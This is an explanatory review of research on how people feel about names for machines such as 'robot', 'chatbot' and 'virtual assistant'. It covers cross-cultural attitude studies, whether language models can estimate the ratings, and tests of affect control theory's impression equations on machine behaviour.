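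People can feel differently about a general name for a machine than about a more specific one. Men rated a "computer" 2.67, 2.36 and 2.03, but a "desktop computer" only 1.39, 1.18 and 0.55, though many of the computers they had used must have been desktops. Shank guessed that students who read "computer" were thinking of a Macintosh laptop. A researcher predicting how people will react to an office PC would therefore do better to use the ratings for "desktop computer".

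Shank's third test compared the ratings of students who said they owned or regularly used each of 17 devices and websites with the ratings of students who didn't. Users gave significantly higher evaluations to ten of the 17. Across all three scales, 21 differences were significant, and users gave the higher rating in 20 of them. Facebook had the widest gap in evaluation, with 2.63 among users and -1.43 among non-users, but there were only seven non-users. Yahoo is better evidence because both groups were reasonably large. Its 32 users rated it 2.50, and the 54 non-users rated it 0.85.

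Using a website may make people like it, or liking it may lead them to use it. Either way, these gaps are the kind of evidence that Shank had said beforehand would count against shared sentiments, because they are differences by experience with a particular technology. He instead emphasized that general experience mattered little. The number of kinds of device a student used was related to 23 of the 240 average ratings, compared with about 12 expected by chance, and hours spent on the internet made no more difference than chance. But the students were about 21 and nearly all had laptops and mobile phones, so the survey couldn't show how people who avoid technology feel about it.

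Affect control theory can account for some division of this kind. According to Heise, members of a subculture share most of the wider culture's sentiments but feel more warmly about the things their group revolves around. Regular users of a website could be such a group, and a researcher would then need separate scores for users and non-users to predict how each would react. This approach works for a website with a clear membership but would be harder to apply to a chatbot that many people use occasionally and without enthusiasm.

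### Software, bots and artificial intelligence

Shank's list had few names that could apply to almost any machine. A later survey by Shank, Burns and colleagues (2020), *Software Program, Bot, or Artificial Intelligence?*, focused on such names because people often use several of them for one product. The same system might be called a chat program, a chat bot or a chat AI. In the survey, 59 American workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, rated 25 general labels. They also estimated how often each kind of technology acts on its own or seems to act intentionally, and the researchers combined these estimates into an agency score.

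The researchers classed 12 labels, such as "robot" and "artificial intelligence", as advanced, meaning autonomous or intelligent. They classed the other 13, such as "laptop" and "website", as traditional. People rated the advanced technologies as less good (0.96 against 1.60) and as having more agency (2.30 against 1.44 on a scale from 0 to 4). The researchers had also expected advanced technologies to seem stronger and livelier, but found no significant difference in either.

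The difference between physical and digital technologies mattered more for potency and activity. Labels for physical technologies, such as "machine" and "robot", scored 1.39 for potency and 0.91 for activity, while labels for digital ones, such as "app" and "software agent", scored 0.63 and 0.12. Agency didn't differ between the two groups. People may associate power and liveliness with moving parts.

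The researchers had predicted that advanced technologies would seem less good because they are less familiar, and people did report hearing their names less often. Familiarity and evaluation were correlated across the labels (0.52). But technologies with more agency also had lower evaluations (-0.55) and tended to be less familiar, so the two explanations are hard to separate with 25 labels. "Smart device" was the only advanced label that was both very familiar and well liked, and its agency score was fairly low, so it fits both explanations.

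"A bot" was the only label with a negative evaluation (-0.38), even though people heard it more often than most of the advanced names. With 59 raters and a standard deviation of 2.03, the true average could be slightly above zero. Without "bot", the average for the advanced technologies would still be only 1.08, so that label doesn't explain their low rating.

People probably disagree about bots because they call many different things bots. In the 2025 survey, a teammate bot in a video game scored 0.51 for evaluation, a customer service bot 0.03, a Twitter bot -1.18 and a spam bot -2.54. Someone asked to rate "a bot" has to pick one of these kinds or blend them.

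General labels are also hard to tell apart, because most of them are mildly positive on all three scales. Heise's figure of 26 raters assumes a list of very different identities, such as murderers and nurses. The labels in this list differed so little that the same formula gives a reliability for potency and activity of only about 0.6 with 26 raters and about 0.75 with 59. For example, "artificial intelligence" scored 1.41 for potency and "software program" 0.76, but a repeat of the survey could well find a much smaller gap. "Bot" is more clearly separate from both, mainly because people like it less.

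The 2020 paper also cites Shank's earlier survey to say that people agree less about technology than about human concepts. That claim is open to the same doubt as his comparison with the Indiana figures. The spread within the 25 labels averaged 1.57 for evaluation, 1.81 for potency and 1.86 for activity, similar to the spread for the technology terms in 2008.

### The feelings behind "chatbot" and "virtual assistant"

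The most recent list has more names for machines that talk to people or act for them. In *Predicting Affective Impressions in Human-Computer Interaction*, Shank, Hammond and Sajjad (2025) had 151 Americans each rate 50 technologies chosen at random from a list of 128. They told people to skip any they didn't know well, and kept the 69 terms skipped less often than average, each rated by at least 35 people.

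The table shows six of them, with the human identity whose scores were closest.

| Name | Evaluation | Potency | Activity | Closest human identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistant | 1.80 | 1.60 | 0.99 | education administrator |
| Robot | 0.69 | 1.91 | 1.32 | mayor |
| Chatbot | 0.09 | -0.07 | 0.74 | unwed parent |
| Humanlike robot | -0.18 | 1.50 | 1.63 | divorce lawyer |
| Spam bot | -2.54 | 0.42 | 1.66 | womaniser |
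| Computer virus | -3.20 | 1.88 | 0.60 | murderess |

A spam bot and a computer virus both seem bad, but the virus seems much more powerful. The humanlike robot scored lower on evaluation than the plain robot, and the 2020 survey had a similar gap between "a humanoid robot" (0.57) and "a robot" (1.27). People seem to feel less warmly towards a robot when it is called humanlike.

Researchers measure how far apart two names are by treating each name's three scores as coordinates and calculating the straight-line distance between the two points. "Chatbot" and "virtual assistant" differ by 1.71 on evaluation, 1.67 on potency and 0.25 on activity, so the distance between them is √(1.71² + 1.67² + 0.25²), or about 2.4 points. The largest distance on the list is 6.6 points, between "computer virus" and "smart phone".

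A difference of 2.4 is too big to be due to sampling error. Someone who calls an airline's help program a chatbot initially feels that it is neutral and a little lively, while someone who calls it a virtual assistant initially feels that it is good and fairly powerful. Affect control theory would therefore predict that they react differently to the same mistake.

The nearby names suggest what the raters had in mind. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, is only 0.3 points from "virtual assistant", while "chatbot" is 0.9 points from "customer service bot". People may have thought of a chatbot as a program on a company's website that misunderstands complaints. The list left out ChatGPT and other recent systems, so the score for "chatbot" may not describe how people feel about them.

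The ratings also come from a narrow group. About 82 per cent of the raters were women, and their average age was 25. The high share of women would matter little for the 1,500 general words in the Indiana survey, because men's and women's averages correlated at 0.89 or more on every scale. It could matter more for technology, as the students' ratings of spyware in 2008 suggest. The list was limited to well-known technologies, but 28 per cent of the people shown "chatbot" and 29 per cent of those shown "virtual assistant" skipped it, so the averages describe only people who felt they knew these names.

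### A robot is not a kind of mayor

Shank and colleagues matched each technology to a human identity so that they could test the theory's predictions on machines and people that start from similar sentiments. From a list of 968 identities, they chose the one whose ratings were closest to the technology's. The closest match for "robot" was "mayor", 0.26 points away. Both were rated as moderately good, quite powerful and fairly active.

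Robots and mayors can have similar ratings without being alike in any other way. The method takes no account of what people or machines do, although some matches look apt, such as "virtual assistant" with "education administrator", since both do organisational work. It also paired Google Translate with a physician, and "mother" was the closest match for GPS, a home security system and a Mars rover. A Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, came out closest to a social worker and "a vacuum robot" closest to a bride, though the two machines' ratings were only 0.2 points apart.

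Which human identity is paired with each machine is partly luck. If two separate groups of 45 people rated the same word, with about the spread of opinion that Shank found, their averages would typically differ by about 0.6 points, more than twice the distance between "robot" and "mayor". Any human identity within that range would be about as good a match. In the 2020 survey, the closest identity to "a robot" was the manager of a branch store.

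Small distances are also easy to find because hundreds of identities share only three dimensions. The same dimensions appear elsewhere in psychology as valence, dominance and arousal. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) uses them to study word meanings and states that they do not capture all psychological meaning. They leave out whether something is alive, has a mother or can be punished.

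Shank's students in 2008 are perhaps the clearest example. Men rated "human" 1.21 for goodness, 1.08 for power and 0.74 for liveliness, and "robot" 1.16, 0.97 and 0.84, a difference of less than 0.2 points on each. Affect control theory's equations take only these three scores for each actor, so they predict that a robot and a human who disappoint the same customer will make almost the same impression on these men. But Zhou and colleagues found that people hold machines less responsible than humans for their actions, and none of the three scores measures blame.

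## Do these feelings differ between countries and over time?

Almost everyone who has rated machine labels on the EPA scales is American, including the students who gave robots and humans nearly the same scores in 2008. In the actdata catalogue, the 2008 list, the 2020 list and a list comparing a human, a computer and an AI in each of 59 jobs all used American raters, as did the 2025 survey. The nearest exception is a 1998 survey that included the word "bot". Its 2,431 raters were internet users who answered an advertisement on Yahoo, and the catalogue gives its context as the internet, not a country.

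Researchers have also collected ratings in Canada, China, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and Morocco, but those ratings mostly cover people and what they do. The Chinese ratings date from the 1990s and the newest Japanese ones from 2002.

### Shared within a culture

Affect control theory allows Japanese and American people to feel differently about robots. Across cultures, it requires only that the three scales make sense to everyone. Shank asked whether people in the same "language-culture", meaning those with a common language and way of life, share sentiments.

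Osgood and his colleagues tested this in the 1960s and 1970s, in work that Mukherjee and Heise describe. They translated only a list of 100 familiar concepts, such as mother, water and moon, for each of 21 language-cultures. People in each place supplied 50 pairs of opposite adjectives in their own language and rated the concepts on them. When the researchers correlated all 1,050 scales with one another, the three strongest patterns were evaluation, potency and activity, and scales from every culture contributed to each. This is good evidence that the dimensions are not an American invention, because the raters supplied the adjectives.

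Ratings of particular words on those scales vary much more. Mukherjee and Heise compared their ratings from Calcutta with American ratings of the same concepts. The correlations for men and women respectively were 0.78 and 0.79 for evaluation, 0.48 and 0.56 for potency, and 0.24 and 0.24 for activity. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation that the two sets of ratings have in common, which is about 60 per cent for evaluation, 23 to 31 per cent for potency and 6 per cent for activity. American ratings are therefore a fair guide to what people in Calcutta think is good or bad, but a very poor guide to what they find lively. The researchers report that unreliable ratings do not explain the low correlations. They also dropped 327 of the 1,500 American concepts, such as Thanksgiving, because these meant little in Bengali culture or had no direct translation.

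People within Calcutta did not always agree closely either. Even among raters who used the scales as intended, men's and women's scores correlated at 0.93 for evaluation but only 0.55 for potency and 0.30 for activity. Men and women in Calcutta agreed about activity barely more than raters in Calcutta and Indiana did. American men and women, by contrast, agreed closely on all three scales, so researchers who extend the theory to another country cannot assume that its people share sentiments as fully as American students do.

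A similar pattern appears within Europe. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) compares English, Polish and French, and reports that the contrast between positive and negative is largely shared, while arousal and dominance differ more. The dominance result is weak evidence about potency, because dominance scales measure how much in control the rater feels, while potency scales measure how powerful the thing seems. Mukherjee and Heise cite a study in which the two correlated at -0.35.

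No study seems to have tested this, but if machine labels behave like other words, a Bengali speaker and an American would probably agree that a computer virus is bad and might disagree about how powerful a robot is.

### Robots in Japan, chatbots in China

Without EPA ratings from other countries, the best evidence comes from attitude questionnaires. Many of these test the common claim that Japanese people like robots more than Westerners do. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* gives the usual reasons for this claim. Japan makes 45 per cent of the world's robots, its government promotes them, and its comics have heroic robots such as Astro Boy. In Shinto, Japan's traditional religion, objects can have souls.

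The evidence for or against differences between countries is weak. In 2006, Bartneck and colleagues compared countries using the Negative Attitudes Toward Robots Scale, a questionnaire about people's unease with robots, and found that Americans were more positive than Japanese people. In a 2008 study, Bartneck found that the robot's design affected which country was more favourable. A later review judged most studies of this kind far too small to detect the differences they were looking for.

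PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* describes larger studies by Folk and colleagues, which looked at chatbots rather than robots. In the first, 675 students at a Canadian university rated how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a friend, a stranger and a chatbot. Students of both East Asian and European descent rated the chatbot lowest, but the gap between the stranger and the chatbot was 0.23 standard deviations among the 419 students of East Asian descent and 0.99 among the 256 of European descent. Among the East Asian students, those born outside Canada expected to enjoy talking to the chatbot slightly more than those born there (*d* = 0.25), which suggests that upbringing plays a part.

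The second study surveyed 360 adults in the United States, 314 in China and 310 in Japan, each group in its own language. Chinese participants expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than to a stranger, while Americans expected the opposite. Japanese participants fell between the two in how keen they were on the chatbot relative to human partners.

Participants then read a text conversation in which one party was labelled either a chatbot or another participant, and learned that the other person had come to feel close to that partner. Americans approved less when the partner was labelled a chatbot, by 0.60 standard deviations. Among Chinese participants the difference was 0.18 and not significant. Japanese participants distinguished between the two partners about as much as Americans did, and were more unnerved than Americans whichever partner they read about. So Japanese people may be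 more willing than Americans to talk to a chatbot themselves, but they were no more comfortable with someone else's attachment to one.

These results also make the Shinto explanation doubtful. Chinese participants scored higher than Japanese ones on belief that things have spirits and on seeing human traits in technology. If Shinto were the main cause, Japanese participants should have scored highest. Folk and colleagues suggest that familiarity may matter too, since social chatbots are especially popular in China. They attribute part of the national difference to seeing human traits in technology. But they measured those beliefs and the attitudes in the same survey, so liking chatbots may instead lead people to see human traits in them.

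One problem is that many participants could not say afterwards whether the conversation had involved a chatbot or a person. Folk and colleagues excluded them, which removed about 10 per cent of the Americans, 29 per cent of the Japanese and 34 per cent of the Chinese. When they were included, all the significant national differences in how people responded to chatbots and humans remained. A more serious limit is that nobody talked to a chatbot, so the study measured only what people expect to feel. The researchers avoided live conversations partly because ChatGPT is unavailable in China.

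These studies have an advantage over most international comparisons: each person rated a friend, a stranger and a chatbot, so the researchers could compare the gaps between those ratings. This helps because people in different countries may use rating scales differently, for example by avoiding the ends, which can look like a difference in opinion.

*How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance* found that Chinese participants rated a service robot as warmer and more humanlike than American participants did, but no more competent. Because the study compared scores directly, it is more exposed to the problem that people in different countries may use rating scales differently. However, the Chinese participants did not give higher ratings for competence, which makes it less likely that they simply chose higher numbers throughout.

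Culture also varies within countries. Xu, Ge and colleagues, in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, found that Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI, and more important to connect with it, than European Americans did. African Americans' answers resembled those of both groups. Only 7 per cent of the raters who scored the 2025 list were Black, so a feeling common among African Americans could barely affect its averages.

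### Have feelings about robots cooled?

Sentiments are supposed to be stable, and feelings about many words do change slowly. Shank and colleagues warn that technology is different, because a device may become obsolete soon after people form a settled view of it. The 2020 and 2025 lists have a few names in common, so comparing them gives a rough test.

| Name | Evaluation, 2020 and 2025 | Potency, 2020 and 2025 | Activity, 2020 and 2025 |
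|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 1.27, 0.69 | 1.48, 1.91 | 1.16, 1.32 |
| Android | 1.05, 0.85 | 1.50, 1.44 | 1.07, 1.03 |
| "Humanoid robot" (2020), "humanlike robot" (2025) | 0.57, -0.18 | 1.48, 1.50 | 0.74, 1.63 |

People seem to see robots as less good in the later list. American men had rated "robot" 1.16 for evaluation in 2008, so the score was about the same in the first two surveys and lower in the third. Robots did not lose power or liveliness, so the change does not look like the fall in ratings of ageing devices, which scored lower on all three scales.

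But the evidence is thin. With 59 raters in 2020 and 41 in 2025, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.3, assuming opinions varied about as much in both surveys. The fall of 0.58 for "robot" is therefore close to the largest difference that chance would usually produce. The raters also came from different websites, and most of those in 2025 were young women. The larger changes for the humanlike robot could come from the new wording, since even small changes in wording can affect ratings a good deal. For example, "a sim" scored 0.92 for evaluation in 2020, while "Sims (from The Sims)", which makes clear that the word refers to video game characters, scored 2.12 in 2025.

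The dates of the ratings are also unclear, because 2020 and 2025 are the years the researchers published the lists. The catalogue gives no collection year for the 2020 ratings. The 2025 list includes "a Twitter bot", so the researchers may have chosen its terms before Twitter changed its name in 2023.

Asking comparable samples the same questions over time gives better evidence of change. The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey with nationally representative samples. Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026) reports that people's perceptions of mind in AI and their moral concern for its welfare rose significantly between 2021 and 2023. ChatGPT was released between those two waves and is an obvious possible cause, but two waves are not enough to separate its effect from that of other events. The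 institute ran another wave in 2025, but the summary gives no results from it.

The AIMS findings are compatible with a fall in the evaluation of robots. On the 2020 list, labels for machines that seemed to act more on their own tended to have lower evaluations. If the same holds over time, Americans could be crediting AI with more of a mind while liking it less. Testing this would require asking the same people for EPA ratings and their views on AI minds, ideally every year or two.

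### Could language models supply the missing ratings?

No published list seems to include EPA ratings of ChatGPT or its competitors. The 2025 list left them out, and nothing in the catalogue is dated after 2022. Asking a language model to estimate the ratings would be an easy way to fill this gap and the gaps for other countries.

Combs, Dametto and colleagues (2025), in *Affective connotations according to LLMs*, tested such estimates for words describing people, behaviour and settings in the United States, France and Germany. Blaison presented the team's work in 2026, and the abstract is in EASP's *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026), a meeting programme. The human ratings covered 2,481 terms for the United States, from 2,615 Americans, and 1,139 terms each for France and Germany, from 700 French and 800 German participants. The researchers prompted GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama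 3.1 in the local language to answer as an average citizen of each country, and each model rated every term five times.

The models' ratings correlated strongly with the human averages, at up to 0.95 for evaluation in English. But they were generally closer to the American ratings than to the others, even for the French company Mistral's model. The models also gave too many extreme scores, an error that a correlation does not detect. If people rate three words 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and a model rates them 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is perfect even though every score is doubled. Affect control theory works by subtracting one score from another, so inflated scores would distort its predictions.

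This may be why *Cultura Ignota* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It compares 2026 ratings from ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini with human ratings from North America, Asia, Africa and Europe, and finds that the models' ratings differ from those of every human culture. The newest human ratings date from 2015, so some of the mismatch could be because people's feelings have changed since then.

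Language models are therefore least reliable for ratings from outside the United States, which researchers need most. Those countries also have no human ratings of machine labels to check the estimates against. Collecting human ratings need not cost much. Mukherjee and Heise paid 40 people in Calcutta about 20 dollars each to rate 1,469 concepts.

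## Can shared feelings about a name predict how a machine's behaviour is judged?

Affect control theorists collect ratings of names to predict what people will think of someone who has just done something, and how they will then try to make sense of it. According to Shank and colleagues, nobody had formally tested whether the theory predicts people's impressions of machines before 2025. Their three studies are the main evidence on whether people's feelings about a name such as "spam bot" can predict how they judge what a spam bot does.

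### How the calculation works

The theory divides an event into an actor, a behaviour and an object, which is the person or thing acted on. In "a spam bot helps a person", the spam bot is the actor, "helps" is the behaviour and the person is the object. People's sentiment about each has scores for evaluation, potency and activity, so nine numbers describe the event. Nine equations turn these into nine new numbers, which are the impressions the event leaves of the actor, behaviour and object.

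*Affect Control Processes* (Hoey, Schröder and Alhothali, 2013) describes how researchers estimated these equations. People read a few hundred short descriptions of events and rated the participants in the context of each event. The researchers then used regression, which finds the weights that best predict one set of ratings from another. The events were between people, so using the equations for machines assumes that the same weights apply.

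Robinson, Smith-Lovin and Wisecup, in *Affect Control Theory*, a handbook chapter from 2006, give the American equation for how good the actor seems after the event. A, B and O stand for the actor, behaviour and object, and the small letters e, p and a stand for evaluation, potency and activity. Ae′ is the actor's evaluation after the event:

Ae′ = −0.098 + 0.468Ae − 0.015Ap − 0.015Aa + 0.425Be − 0.069Bp − 0.106Ba + 0.055Oe − 0.020Op − 0.001Oa + 0.048AeBe + 0.130BeOe + 0.027ApBp + 0.068BpOp + 0.007AaBa − 0.038AeBp − 0.010AeBa + 0.013ApBe − 0.014ApOa − 0.058BeOp − 0.070BpOe − 0.002BpOa + 0.010BaOe + 0.019BaOp + 0.026AeBeOe − 0.006ApBpOp + 0.031AaBaOa + 0.033AeBpOp + 0.018ApBpOa

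The actor's reputation (0.468Ae) and how nice the behaviour is (0.425Be) have the largest weights. The term 0.130BeOe depends on both the behaviour and its target, so it raises the score of an actor who is kind to good people or harsh to bad ones, and lowers the score of one who does the opposite.

The chapter prints the constant as −0.98, which looks like a misprint for −0.098. With −0.98, a person who helps another person would score 1.10, barely above the 0.92 that people give to "a person" who has done nothing. With −0.098, the score would be 1.98, which is much more believable.

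Shank and colleagues publish the ratings needed to work out the spam bot example. "A spam bot" scores −2.54, 0.42 and 1.66, "helps" scores 3.43, 2.56 and 1.62, and "a person" scores 0.92, 0.59 and 0.43. The spam bot's scores contribute −1.22 to the result, the behaviour's contribute 1.11 and the person's 0.04. The terms that multiply scores together contribute −0.10, and so does the constant.

The total is −0.27, so the equation predicts that people will see a spam bot that helps someone as close to neutral, much better than spam bots in general but well below a person who does the same thing. Two of the multiplied terms almost cancel out, because the spam bot loses 0.42 for a good deed that doesn't fit its bad reputation and gains 0.41 for being kind to someone good.

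### Deflection

Deflection is the sum of the squared differences between the nine sentiments and the nine impressions:

D = (Ae′ − Ae)² + (Ap′ − Ap)² + (Aa′ − Aa)² + (Be′ − Be)² + … + (Oa′ − Oa)²

For the helpful spam bot, the first of these terms is (−0.27 + 2.54)², or about 5.2. Calculating the other eight terms requires the other eight equations. Robinson and colleagues calculate a total deflection of 2.0 for "employee corrects boss", a slightly awkward event, and 19.0 for "nurse abandons patient". Because the differences are squared, one large difference can add more to the total than several small ones.

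If a "virtual assistant" and a "chatbot" each disappoint a person, the equation predicts that the virtual assistant's evaluation will fall from 1.80 to −0.81 and the chatbot's from 0.09 to −1.22. The virtual assistant keeps only a small part of its advantage. Its evaluation also falls twice as far, so its squared difference is 6.8, compared with 1.7 for the chatbot. A company that calls its program a virtual assistant should therefore expect customers to find the same failure more jarring, but still to think slightly better of the program.

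Full sets of equations also exist for Canada, Japan and Germany. *Affect Control Theory and Impression Formation* reports that equations from different cultures are similar. The theory's software, Interact, uses the American equations for any culture that has none of its own, according to Heise's help page, hosted by the University of Waterloo. Anyone who wants to predict how machines are judged in another country therefore has equations to start from, and mainly lacks ratings of machine names.

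### The first tests on machines

In their first study, Shank and colleagues compared 55 technologies with the human identities that had the most similar ratings, such as "robot" with "mayor". They put each technology and each identity into four sentences, in which it helped, pleased, failed or disappointed a person, making 220 sentences about technologies and 220 about humans. Each of 405 American adults read 30 of the sentences and rated the actor on the three scales, so about 25 people rated each sentence. The researchers counted a prediction as accurate if it was within one point of the average rating.

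In the other two studies, each machine sometimes did something to a person and sometimes had something done to it by a person. In one, 241 people rated eight machines that converse, such as Siri and "a chatbot", in sentences with 15 behaviours, such as "misunderstands", "harasses" and "obeys". In the other, 236 people rated eight machines that move, such as "a drone" and "a robotic dog", in sentences with 12 behaviours, such as "hits", "watches" and "flees from".

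The table shows the percentage of accurate predictions.

| What people rated | Evaluation | Potency | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans as actors | 86.4 | 60.9 | 87.3 |
| Matched technologies as actors | 66.4 | 55.9 | 77.2 |
| Conversing machines as actors | 67.5 | 67.5 | 66.7 |
| Conversing machines as objects | 64.2 | 95.0 | 56.7 |
| Moving machines as actors | 81.3 | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Moving machines as objects | 58.3 | 71.9 | 52.1 |

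In the first study, the predictions were significantly better for humans than for technologies on evaluation and activity. The predictions for potency were mediocre for both, and the five-point gap between them could easily be due to chance.

The human and the machine in each pair started with nearly the same sentiments, so the equations predict nearly the same impression of both. The evaluation predictions were accurate for 190 of the human sentences and 146 of the technology ones, so in at least 44 pairs they were accurate for the human but not for the matching machine. In many of these pairs, people presumably judged the machine differently from a human who had done the same thing. Something other than the three scores must have affected their judgement.

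People may hold machines less responsible for what they do, as Zhou and colleagues found in their meta-analysis. Another possibility is that some of the sentences were hard to imagine. Few people have an opinion about a fingerprint recognition algorithm that pleases someone, and raters may have given vague answers when a sentence made little sense. Shank and colleagues acknowledge that many behaviours don't suit many machines, which is why they used narrower sets of machines and behaviours in the other two studies.

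Predictions about moving machines were better when the machine was the actor. The paper reports a 28-point gap for evaluation and repeats this figure in its summary, but its own percentages, 81.3 and 58.3, differ by 23 points. The reported significance test also fits a gap of 23. The gaps for potency and activity were about 17 and 21 points.

The equations may do worse when a machine is the target of an action because they were built on human victims. *Affect Control Theory and Impression Formation* gives the example of an athlete who strangles a coach, which makes the athlete seem bad but also makes the coach seem cowardly, and so less good and less powerful. People may not think any less of a robot because someone hits it. But these two studies had no sentences with a human in the machine's place, so they can't show whether the problem is the machines or whether the equations are worse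 at predicting impressions of targets in general.

### How accurate is accurate?

Shank and colleagues report average accuracy of 67.5 per cent for evaluation, 75.8 per cent for potency and 65.1 per cent for activity across the five sets of predictions about technology. They conclude that the theory's predictions are right between two-thirds and three-quarters of the time.

That conclusion depends on the cutoff of one point, or one step on the rating scale, which the researchers say they chose arbitrarily. With a cutoff of half a point, accuracy in the first study drops to about 35 per cent for technologies and 45 per cent for humans. With two points, it rises to over 90 per cent for technologies and over 95 per cent for humans. Accuracy is higher for humans each time, so the comparison between humans and machines doesn't depend on the cutoff. These percentages are roughly what one would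 expect if the predictions were typically off by about 1 point for technologies and 0.8 for humans.

An error of 1 point is large, since "robot" and "chatbot" are only 0.6 points apart on evaluation. Disagreement among the raters explains little of this error. If people disagreed about the sentences as much as they do about the names, an average of 25 ratings would rarely be off by a whole point.

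The percentages are also hard to interpret because the paper reports no baseline. The simplest baseline would predict that the event changes nothing, so that a drone that watches someone seems exactly as good, powerful and lively as drones in general. If this did nearly as well as the equations, the equations would add little. It would probably do badly on evaluation after a behaviour such as "disappoints", which should change the evaluation of a well-liked machine by more than two points. But it might do very well where the equations had their best result, 95 per cent for the potency of conversing machines as objects. The researchers suggest that this figure is so high because being spoken to rarely makes anyone seem weaker or stronger. Without this figure, the average accuracy for machines as objects falls from 66 to 61 per cent.

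To test whether feelings about the name matter, a researcher could use a different baseline that gives every technology the same average sentiment, and see how much worse the predictions become. The equation above suggests they might not become much worse. If a name's evaluation is one point higher, the predicted impression rises by about 0.65 points after "helps" and by only 0.3 after "disappoints".

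The 55 technologies have an average evaluation of 1.25. If a researcher gave this score to all of them, the predicted evaluation after "disappoints" would change by more than a point for only two names, the spam bot and the computer virus, and after "helps" for about four. Shank and colleagues may have used a slightly different version of the equation, but the pattern would hold because most of the technologies have fairly similar, mildly positive ratings. With a one-point cutoff, then, the first study mainly tests whether people judge a machine by what it does, and only weakly tests whether the ratings of particular names improve the predictions.

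A better test would use names that people feel very differently about and check whether each name's own ratings give better predictions than the average does. The researchers' existing data should be enough to try this. They also suggest using technologies from other parts of the scales, since the obsolete devices and weapons in Shank's 2008 survey had more varied ratings.

The events were also single sentences about unspecified people, so participants weren't judging their own experiences with a device such as an Amazon Echo. The researchers think the theory may do better with newer systems such as ChatGPT, because these seem more humanlike. That is plausible, but impressions also depend on how much agency and responsibility people attribute to a partner, and fluent conversation doesn't necessarily determine those judgements.

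### Less powerful, but no less good

An earlier experiment by Shank, *Impressions of Computer and Human Agents after Interaction* (2014), compared impressions of computers and humans that had done the same thing. It found, in the words of its subtitle, that a computer identity "weakens power but not goodness impressions". Shank and colleagues add that, in this study and one from 2013, impressions of computers were usually less extreme than impressions of humans, often because people saw the computers as having less agency.

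Affect control theory could account for this if people already thought of computers as weak, but the men in Shank's 2008 survey rated "computer" as much more powerful than "human". If the participants in the experiment felt anything like this, their sentiments would have made the computer seem more powerful than the human after the same act, not less. Agency is a better explanation. People may think a computer can do a great deal and still not give it credit for a forceful act, because they think someone else decided on it. The potency scale doesn't distinguish the power to do things from the power to decide on them.

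The 2025 results don't show the same pattern. Predictions were clearly worse for machines than for humans on goodness and liveliness, but not on power. This doesn't contradict the 2014 study, which compared impressions of computers with impressions of humans, whereas the 2025 study compared impressions with predictions. Still, if a computer identity generally weakened impressions of power, the equations should have overestimated the power of machines more than that of the matching humans. Poor power predictions for both may have hidden this difference.

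### Machines as possessions

The theory seems to work better when the machine isn't an actor. In *Products as Affective Modifiers of Identities* (2017), Shank and Lulham tested whether a product changes how people see its owner. They treated the product like an adjective. The theory already has equations that predict the feeling about a phrase such as "sadistic doctor" from the feelings about its two words. Shank and Lulham used these equations, unchanged, for phrases such as "a manager with a tablet computer".

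A sample of 249 Americans rated six identities, including a salesclerk, an entrepreneur and a Scrooge, twelve products (cars, phones and computers), and the 72 combinations of an identity with a product. No one rated both a combination and its parts. People thought a salesclerk with a Mustang, an American sports car, was more powerful and lively than other salesclerks, but no better or worse. An entrepreneur with a Mustang seemed slightly worse and less powerful than other entrepreneurs.

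The predictions explained between 78 and 87 per cent of the variation in the ratings of the combinations, which is impressive for equations developed for personality traits and emotions. But for evaluation, or how good the combinations seemed, the identities alone explained over 90 per cent of the variation in the researchers' own regressions. Adding the products explained only 1.3 percentage points more, partly because people liked all the products.

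The products mattered far more for activity. Adding them to the identities raised the share of variation explained from 41.5 to 88.2 per cent for activity, and from 68.4 to 87.5 per cent for potency. Once the researchers accounted for people's feelings about a product, its status and whether it had a brand name made little difference, although cars made their owners seem livelier than the ratings alone would predict.

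These results are good evidence that people use their feelings about a machine's name, at least when judging its owner. Shank and Lulham could show this because they compared predictions with and without the product, a comparison missing from the 2025 studies. They also used the name in a simpler way, since people only had to combine two feelings and didn't have to decide whether a phone can be responsible for anything.

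### Restoring the expected meaning

Besides predicting impressions, affect control theory includes the affect control principle, the idea that people act to keep deflection small. Robinson and colleagues describe it as a control system, like a thermostat that compares a room's temperature with the set temperature. Sentiments correspond to the set temperature, impressions to the current temperature, and deflection to the difference between them.

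To predict a behaviour, researchers keep the participants the same and solve the equations for the behaviour that would make deflection as low as possible. This gives ratings for evaluation, potency and activity, and the researchers look up the verb with the closest ratings. For example, after an employee corrects a boss, the employee's behaviour that would reduce deflection most has an evaluation of 1.96, a potency of −0.37 and an activity of 0.86, which is closest to "admire". The boss could instead reduce deflection by instructing, reassuring or counselling the employee.

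Sometimes no behaviour is enough. In the example of a nurse who abandons a patient, no verb in the dictionary could undo the deflection of 19.0. The theory then predicts that observers will redefine what happened, and researchers can solve the same equations for a new label:

- If observers change their minds about the nurse, the best-fitting identity has scores of −2.34, 0.00 and −0.69, which is closest to "malcontent".
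- If they change their minds about the act, they might decide that the nurse was accommodating a patient who wanted to be left alone.
- If they change their minds about the patient, no identity fits. The nearest ones are very bad, powerful and lively, such as "gangster".

A good deal of evidence supports the principle among people. Hoey and colleagues cite studies in which the principle explained what mock leaders said in a simulated business game and how people took turns in small groups. *Learning affective meanings that derives the social behavior using Bidirectional Encoder Representations* (2022) counts more than a hundred articles, chapters and books that test or apply the theory.

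Shank and colleagues leave testing the control principle for machines as the next step, and no direct test seems to have appeared since. Their results are a necessary first step because the principle uses the same equations. If the predicted impressions are off by a point, the predicted repairs will be off too, and squaring the differences makes large errors worse.

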